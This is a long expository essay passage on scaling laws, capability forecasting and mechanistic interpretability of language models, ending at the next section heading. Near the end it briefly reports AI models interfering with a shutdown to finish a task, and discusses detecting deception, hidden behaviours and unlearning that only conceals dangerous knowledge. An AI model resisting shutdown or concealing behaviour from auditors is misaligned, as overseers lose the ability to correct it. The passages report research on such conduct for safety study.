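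The critics' most important point is that learning mechanics does not cover which procedure a particular trained network uses, so even a complete version would not let an inspector check whether a model was likely to deceive its users. Simon and colleagues accept this limit. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a trained network's internal steps to biology, and the study of its behaviour to psychology. Their theory could not replace the other two, but it might help them, for example by showing when researchers are right to assume that a network's features are separate and easy to locate.

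The paper lists ten open problems that its authors expect a theory to solve within the next decade, so people will be able to check their prediction. The problems include explaining why sharpness rises, defining a "feature" mathematically, and calculating from a network's data and design how quickly its loss will fall as it grows. Engineers can already measure that rate and use it to plan larger models, but no theory can reliably predict it.

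## What more computing power makes predictable and what it does not

Before committing months of computing time to a large model, developers usually train a series of small ones, plot how the loss falls as model size increases, and extend the curve. The formulas for these curves, called scaling laws, predict loss well, but they are a much weaker guide to what a model can do, which is what its users care about.

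### The formula and its correction

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, is the best-known early paper on the subject. The team found that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the training compute. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage. They recommended spending most of any extra compute on a bigger model and relatively little on more text. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

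Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that parameters and tokens should instead grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used about the same compute. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov reproduced the disagreement with networks of only two layers. The disagreement depends on whether researchers count the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers.

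Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can be sure what word comes after "my favourite colour is". The second term is the cost of having a finite model, and the third is the cost of having finite data.

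Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data points from a graph in that paper and fitted the formula again, in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024).

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

The original numbers fitted the recovered points badly. Their stated margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and the DeepMind team had probably done fewer than 500. The original formula also implied that a model like Chinchilla should be trained on far more than the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that the team used. The corrected formula agrees with a ratio of about 20, so the practical advice still holds even though the numbers behind it were wrong.

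### What ten times the compute buys

For Chinchilla, N^0.3478 is about 5,915, so the corrected formula gives a size term of 482.01 / 5,915 = 0.082. The data term, calculated the same way, is 0.075, and adding E brings the predicted loss to 1.974. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with ten times as much compute can make both N and D about 3.16 times as large.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
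|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Same compute, bigger model, less text | 280 billion | 350 billion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 |
| Ten times the compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |

Ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the loss by less than 3%. The typical probability that the model gives to the right token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%, and even a model with unlimited compute would reach only 16.2%. But these small gains multiply across tokens, so the larger model would give a typical 1,000-token passage a probability nearly 10²³ times as high as Chinchilla would.

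The part of the loss that training can remove, L − E, falls by about a third. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the true value of both α and β is 1/3. If so, and if N and D each grow as the square root of compute, the removable loss is proportional to compute to the power −1/6. Halving it would then take 2⁶ = 64 times the compute. At the fivefold annual growth Epoch AI has measured, that increase would take about two and a half years.

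Such forecasts have worked across large differences in compute. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The forecast holds only if the large model follows the same recipe as the small ones and its hyperparameters are equally well chosen, which is one reason engineers want hyperparameters that transfer between model sizes.

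### Why the exponents are a puzzle

All five numbers in the formula come from fitting curves to finished training runs. Simon and colleagues put scaling laws in the same category as Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which described orbits for about seventy years before Newton derived them from gravity. When people know a law only from measurement, they can't tell from it where it will stop holding. Engineers also have to measure again when they change the training text or the network's design, so they can use scaling laws to make good predictions about larger versions of a familiar model, but not about untried changes.

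Many theorists have looked for the explanation in the training text. A few words are very common and most are rare, with frequencies that roughly follow a power law. If facts and skills are distributed in the same way, and networks learn the common ones first, loss will also fall as a power law. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) turned a related idea into a numerical prediction in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*.

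They start from the fact that words far apart in a text are less closely related than neighbouring words. Suppose the correlation between tokens n places apart fades as n^(−b). Anyone who estimates it from P tokens of text will make a random error of about 1/√P, so a network can learn only from correlations larger than that. It can therefore use tokens up to a distance of about P^(1/2b). Suppose also that the removable uncertainty about the next token falls as n^(−g) when a reader can see n earlier tokens. Putting the two together, the removable loss falls as

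P^(−g/2b).

In TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, b is 0.88 and g is 0.325, so a network needs about 3.4 times as much text to use tokens twice as far back, and the predicted exponent is 0.185. The predicted exponent is 0.141 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small language models on both collections, and the loss curves matched the predictions with no numbers adjusted to fit.

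This is a real derivation, but it has gaps. The networks in these experiments could use only a few tens of earlier tokens, while current models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once. There are far too many possible word sequences to find g by direct counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained networks. Networks of several designs gave the same value, which is good evidence that g is a property of the text. The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to use everything within its reach. Experiments support this for these networks, but Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow ones.

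A power law in the loss may not require power laws in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues generated sequences from random walks over about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 random links. The sequences contained no power law, but the loss of two-layer transformers trained on them still followed one, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data.

Liu and Gore attribute the exponents mainly to the network. The last step of a language model, softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities. The model can approach certainty only by pushing the scores further apart, and the slopes that drive training shrink as it does. Liu and Gore argue that this slows training with an exponent of 1/3 for a wide range of data. When they estimated the exponent from four models in Pythia, a public series, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*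 (2026) extends the argument to the softmax steps inside a transformer, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones.

Liu and Gore's account implies that better text changes A and B but not the exponents, while Cagnetta's implies that text with different statistics would change the data exponent. Liu and Gore suggest that both could be right, with the text setting the exponent early in training, when a model's predictions are still vague, and softmax setting it later. Their view also implies that the number of training steps limits pre-training more than the supply of new text does, so reusing text could help more than people expect. Training one model design on several large bodies of text with different values of b and g would be a good test of the two accounts.

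Existing measurements make it hard to choose between the theories, partly because the measured exponents depend on how people fit the curve. Barkeshli and colleagues find that leaving out the constant E can make an exponent look less than half its true size. They also object that the two-variable formula from Hoffmann and colleagues has little theoretical support and often fits worse than separate curves for size and data. They measure a data exponent of about 0.5 for ordinary text, well above both theories' predictions, but they used two-layer networks.

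Rigorous mathematics is further behind. It covers linear models and some shallow networks, but not transformers, according to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026). *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives exact scaling laws for a toy language model that predicts each token from only the one before it. Enoch and Dohmatob write that first-principles explanations "remain limited even in simple settings".

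### From loss to ability

Loss is an average over every token, including commas and the second halves of common phrases, so it can fall smoothly while the model gets much better at arithmetic or no better at all. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that when the training text stays the same, models with the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, training length or architecture. A developer can therefore forecast how far a model will move along the curve relating loss to ability, but that curve differs greatly between tasks, and ability does not always rise as loss falls.

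In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of three-digit addition and similar sums, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, and then scores jumped at 13 billion parameters.

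Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models' answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, mistakes in different digits are independent, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the chance of getting a digit wrong.

| Compute | Each digit right | All ten digits right |
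|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 80% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 60% |

A researcher who counts only perfect answers sees almost nothing for the first two rows and then a sudden ability, while one who counts correct digits sees steady progress and can predict the later rows. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two measures, neither of which gave partial credit. They also made image networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a similarly strict measure.

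Their reply explains many of the jumps, but the jumps still matter, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong line may not run. A smooth measure helps with forecasting only if somebody has already thought of the task and found such a measure on which weak models show some progress. The dispute is therefore more about whether people could have foreseen the sudden arrival of useful abilities than about whether it can happen. For many tasks, they could have foreseen it if they had measured the right thing.

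### Forecasting accuracy on a test

More recent work tries to predict scores on particular tests directly. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a formula that predicts accuracy from training compute. The formula describes the results of 130 training runs on twelve common tests, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the length of the text given to the model, and its formula also worked for models that were not used to fit it, whose training compute varied by a factor of 1,000.

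*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports less regular patterns on other tasks. Performance improves steadily with scale on some, levels off on others and gets worse on a few, so no single simple formula fits them all. The researchers instead trained a neural network to predict how performance would change with further scaling. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for a standard S-shaped formula, and it also worked on types of model and task that were not in its training data. The predictions are clearly better, but they come from another network that people would have to explain rather than a formula they could read.

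Performance trends can also reverse as models grow. OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. But on a task about judging whether a bet had been wise, regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had done worse as they grew. GPT-4 did very well on that task, although the earlier trend suggested it would do badly.

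Training after pre-training adds further uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that it often brings out latent abilities, so models with similar pre-training compute can perform very differently. The paper therefore estimates the best performance developers are likely to get from a given amount of compute, instead of a single expected score. That is sensible for anyone worried about dangerous abilities, because later training may make a model far more capable than its first version.

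### What the capability index shows

Average scores over many tests are steadier than scores on single tests. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

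The line matched scores well for almost two years, then was too low for one model. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and adding 14 points a year gives about 167 for November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, about half a year ahead of the line. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention the possibility that AI is now speeding up AI research, but caution that the score is "just one data point".

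Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier break in the trend to April 2024, when the pace of progress nearly doubled. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. A scaling law for pre-training loss accounts for neither, so it could not have predicted the change. The index also plots scores against dates, not compute, so its slope reflects both bigger training runs and better methods and does not show how much ten times the compute alone would raise scores.

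A model's overall score can hide how much its performance varies between tasks. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Lee put its overall score at 166, three points below Epoch AI's November figure, so small differences between models deserve little weight. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two with the highest index scores, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

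### Before a run with ten times the compute

A developer planning to train a model like Chinchilla with ten times the compute could predict that the loss would be close to 1.92, and that about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens would be a good use of that compute. If smaller models trained in the same way had improved steadily on a test, the developer could usually forecast the new model's accuracy on it too, though with less confidence if later training was going to change. The forecast would be weakest for tasks that every smaller model had failed by every measure tried, and the developer would have no forecast for tasks nobody had thought to test.

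These limits matter most when a developer needs to know whether a model will have a particular ability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network. No known formula can predict this from a loss of 1.92. The developer can test smaller models for partial progress, such as completing some steps of an attack, but would still have to test the large model repeatedly during training and again after any later training that might bring out more of its abilities.

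## How much is known about the inside of trained models

Scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict text, but they don't explain how it does so. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the steps a model takes from its parameters and activations. They have come close to a complete account only for very small networks that do simple mathematics.

### Addition on a clock face

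In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a transformer that had learned modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 makes 3, because the count starts again after 12. The network learned to add on a clock with 113 numbers. It had about 226,000 parameters, with one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, followed by a layer of 512 neurons, which each add up their inputs and apply the nonlinear function.

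The network first turns each number into an angle, which it stores as a cosine and a sine, the coordinates of a point on a circle. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 7 becomes 210°, with a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of −0.50, and 8 becomes 240°, with a cosine of −0.50 and a sine of −0.87.

It then adds the two angles using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

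sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b.

For 7 and 8, the first line gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is at 90°, which is the angle for 3. The network cannot multiply two numbers exactly, so the attention layer and the neurons approximate these products.

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score:

cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) cos c + sin(a + b) sin c.

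In the example, the model outputs 3 because it has the highest score, 1. Its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours would be only 3.2° apart, and the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network uses five circles, where the gap between neighbours is 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large, reaching 166° on the last. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

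Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the computation. When they kept only the components of the final scores for the five circles, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had only been adding noise. Deleting any one of the five made the loss much worse. The neurons' combined output has ten important directions, a sine and a cosine for each circle, and removing them raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing at random (4.73). They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by 3% and caused no extra errors. Such formulas fit the other 79 neurons less well.

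These tests compare the account with the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers, so the account is explanatorily faithful in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. It is also far shorter than a list of the network's 226,000 parameters.

### Grokking

The same work explained a puzzle called grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has learned its training examples. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose sharply to almost 100%.

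The clock method developed over thousands of passes, though it looks like a sudden discovery. Nanda and colleagues knew which five circles the finished network used, so they could test how well earlier versions did with only those circles, or without them. In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training sums. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually built the clock method while still relying on memorised answers, which added errors on new sums. The memorised part then faded, and accuracy on new sums jumped.

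Training included weight decay, which steadily pushes weights to be smaller. The clock method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it once both give the right answers. The networks grokked only with weight decay or some other measure against overfitting. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also analyses grokking in terms of one circuit that generalises and another that memorises.

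This is a rare case in which researchers can see how a preference for a simpler solution produces generalisation. It helps less with forecasting. Nanda and colleagues could measure the hidden progress only because they had already explained the finished network, and they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

### Other networks, other methods

Researchers hoped that networks trained on the same task would learn the same method, so that one explanation would cover many networks. Some evidence supports this. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

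But networks without attention can learn modular addition in a different way, according to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024). Ziqian Zhong and colleagues discovered one such method in 2023 and called it the "pizza" algorithm. It finds the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. For 7 and 8 on a 12-hour clock, this midpoint lies in the direction of 225°. Doubling that gives 450°, or one full turn plus 90°, so the answer is again 3. Unlike the clock method, this method fails on a given circle when the two numbers are on opposite sides, such as 1 and 7, because the midpoint is then the centre and has no direction. The network has to rely on its other circles instead. Small changes to the network's design or starting weights could change which method it learned, and some networks used both at once.

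Researchers also disagreed about networks that had learned group multiplication. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five cards. The network takes two rearrangements as input and must output the single one that has the same effect as doing both. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the clock explanation to this task. According to the paper, the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and scores each candidate answer by how nearly undoing it would restore the original order.

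Dashiell Stander and colleagues explained similar networks differently. They found neurons that sorted the rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that move the first card to third place, and argued that the network combined information about many cosets. Both teams had experimental evidence for their explanations. In 2024 Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues found structure that neither explanation had covered and proposed a third. They tested all three by trying to turn each into a proof that the network was accurate. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee of accuracy, while the new one guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on five-item rearrangements.

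That task has only 14,400 possible inputs, and the networks had one hidden layer. Even so, the first two accounts by experts with full access were plausible but incomplete, and the third gave a strong guarantee for fewer than half of the networks. An explanation of a large model may be wrong in similar ways, and the errors would be much harder to find.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

No one has explained a whole language model the way Nanda and colleagues explained their small network. According to Anthropic (2025), its interpretability team has usually looked first for features, which are patterns that stand for something, and then for circuits, which are connected features that carry out a step of the computation.

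Features would be most convenient if each were a single neuron, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives an example with three neurons, in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread.

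Two neurons can store three concepts, for example. Their activations define a plane, and three arrows in the plane can point 120° apart, one for each concept. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, a later layer that reads along the first arrow gets 1. Along the other two arrows it gets cos 120° = −0.5, which the nonlinear function turns into zero. If the first two concepts are present together, however, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. A network can therefore store more concepts than it has neurons, with little error if few of them occur at the same time.

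A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It turns a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of features, f, and then uses the features to rebuild the activations as x̂. Training reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes the sum of the feature strengths, which are never negative, so most features are zero for any one input. Researchers name a feature by reading the text that activates it most strongly. The 30 million features that Amodei mentioned came from this kind of work.

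The result depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the model. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. A bigger autoencoder may split one feature into several narrower ones. It may also learn a feature for words beginning with S that is inactive for "short", because a separate feature for "short" also encodes its first letter. A researcher who relied on the first feature's name would then make wrong predictions.

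### Tracing one answer

Features alone do not explain how a model reaches an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024.

The researchers trained a replacement for the model's neurons with 30 million features. For a particular prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. This produced an attribution graph, a network of features joined by arrows. They removed the weak contributions and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

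When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The graph showed both a shortcut from Dallas to Austin and a two-step route, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "say a capital" to produce the answer.

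The graph describes the replacement, so Lindsey and colleagues then changed the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

| Change inside the model | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the Dallas features | The capital of another state |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | Something other than a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | Sacramento |

The last row is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, because there would be no reason to expect Sacramento if the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin.

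According to Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers at several organisations, including Google DeepMind and the interpretability company Goodfire, have since repeated and extended this work. But Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples came from the successes. Even in those cases, they thought they had found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also copies the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. In the Dallas example, it can show what the model did with information about the city, but not why the attention layers took information from that part of the prompt.

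The work is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reported in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Current models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

### Residue, random networks and practical tests

Autoencoders leave out part of the activations they copy, and the loss can greatly reduce a model's performance. In 2024 OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million features and had the model continue from the copy. The model then performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. In attribution graphs, "error nodes" represent what the features miss, and nobody can interpret them.

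Newer methods have a similar gap. The J-lens, which Anthropic researchers use to translate internal activity into words, accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude, according to a passage Viswanath quotes from their paper. That share is only a rough guide to importance, since a tenth of the activity could largely determine some answers. But Viswanath reports that the rest also affects what a model does.

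A more basic worry is that an explanation may look convincing even when there is nothing to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found that a standard analysis detected brain activity related to human emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem, because several of its methods produce plausible explanations for networks with random parameters. Earlier that year, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers and found features that scored about as well on standard measures of interpretability as features from trained transformers.

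One likely reason is that a random network still gives similar activations to similar texts, so an autoencoder can pick up patterns in the text that the network never learned to use. Some features may still be useful, but a readable name is weak evidence about the network. Experiments such as swapping Texas for California are much better evidence, because they predict how a particular answer will change. Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and state a margin of uncertainty.

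Autoencoders have also done poorly against simpler tools. Researchers usually compare them with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations trained on labelled examples to detect something, such as a harmful request. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 datasets, including cases with little data or wrong labels, where one might expect autoencoders to help. Adding autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found that autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests, and it cut back its work on autoencoders.

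Probes need labelled examples of what they are meant to find, while an autoencoder may reveal something nobody thought to look for. The comparisons are therefore stronger evidence against using autoencoders for detection than against using them to get ideas. But researchers had hoped that if autoencoders found a model's real concepts, they would be better for both uses.

### The return to single neurons

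In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on individual neurons too soon. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that earlier comparisons had used the combined output of a layer, which mixes the neurons' contributions together. When they used the neurons' own activations instead, they needed about 100 times fewer units to explain the same behaviour. With a better way of calculating each neuron's influence, neurons did as well as autoencoder features.

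Their main test was grammatical agreement. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is". To test a circuit, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation and measured how much of the preference remained:

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing).

Suppose the right verb scores 5 points higher than the wrong one in the whole model, 1 point higher when every neuron is set to its average value, and 4 points higher with the circuit alone. The circuit's faithfulness is then (4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 3/4. Arora and colleagues reached a faithfulness close to 1 with about 200 neurons in a version of Meta's Llama that has about 459,000.

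They also repeated the Dallas example in Llama. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude, and changing the activity of five of these groups changed the answer. On 50 similar questions, adjusting one neuron was usually enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital.

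Finding the same steps in another model with another method is good evidence that the steps are real. But Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. A circuit has even more connections than neurons. For grammatical agreement, they needed about 100,000 to get a faithfulness above 0.8.

The idea reached a wider audience in October, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the famous evidence for superposition, which he helped to find in 2019, had been a mistake. He now says that the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In language models, he thinks most of a neuron's apparently unrelated functions grow out of one another. For example, one neuron first detected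 the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. From preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

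His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others then published measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a Qwen model, its loss rose by 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

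They call the effect of removing the weak activations modest, but a small change in loss can be important. According to the corrected scaling formula, ten times the compute would lower the loss of a model like Chinchilla by less than 3%. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but the weak activations probably contribute a fair amount to the model's performance.

The number of neurons a model needs for each token is also an obstacle to understanding it. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models to find how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Larger models also needed more neurons per token in the other three families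 that don't use a mixture-of-experts design, though in one family the number rose only 1.4-fold.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the output, as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes "John" more likely in the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact.

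If these findings hold up, researchers can study a model's own parts without first training an imperfect copy, which removes one source of residue and makes results easier to compare. The findings weaken the case that superposition makes neurons unreadable, but they do not show that concepts never overlap. Llama's 459,000 neurons all add to a shared running total of only 4,096 numbers per token, so many of their contributions must overlap there. Attention layers also need their own explanation. Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to need different tools for neurons, attention and the running total, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

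Critics think the claims go too far. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and is now at Google DeepMind, disputes the claims. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models.

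Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be roughly right, because Cammarata is estimating how many parts have a main job that people can name, while Hilton is referring to how much of the model's workings people can explain, including how the parts combine. Jonas and Kording could have named the job of every transistor in their microprocessor, since each one is a switch, without understanding how it ran *Donkey Kong*. Neurons that stand for Texas or "say a capital" are much more informative than switches, but an explanation still has to show how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer.

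It is also uncertain how far the results apply to the strongest models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot check the results on private models with undisclosed designs, though some of the work probably applies to those models too. Cammarata says he found similar results in open models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

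### Full explanation or useful tools

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to fully explain how models work. In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now prefers to start with a specific safety problem, try the simplest method first, and judge progress on tasks with measurable results.

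Researchers can sometimes investigate a model's behaviour without analysing its neurons. In one experiment, AI models sometimes interfered with a shutdown to finish a task, which looked like self-preservation. DeepMind researchers later read the written reasoning of one such model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear that allowing the shutdown came first, the behaviour disappeared.

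Leo Gao of OpenAI replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which argues that full understanding is still a realistic goal and worth the effort. Knowing the cause of a fault lets engineers fix it properly, whereas a patch for one symptom may fail in a new situation. Gao had also helped develop a way to train models that are easier to understand in the first place. He and his colleagues forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections, and found circuits small enough for people to follow. They had not managed to keep models this understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

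The main weakness of the pragmatic approach is that it tests only for problems somebody has already thought of. A probe that detects known kinds of deception may miss a new kind, and its developers would have no warning. The ambitious approach could in principle find the new kind, but only if the explanation is nearly complete. Explaining 99% of a model would not prove that it is honest, because the deception could be in the remaining 1%. For this reason, Nanda has argued that interpretability should be one safeguard among several.

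The two approaches are easier to combine in practice than in principle, because research on how models work can produce useful tools before it produces a full explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately hidden in a model.

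Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning" methods, meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. The treated models did worse on tests of that knowledge, but evidence from their neurons indicated that most of the methods had hidden it without removing it. Someone who looked only at the models' answers might have thought it was gone.

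## The argument that a superintelligence would be beyond human comprehension

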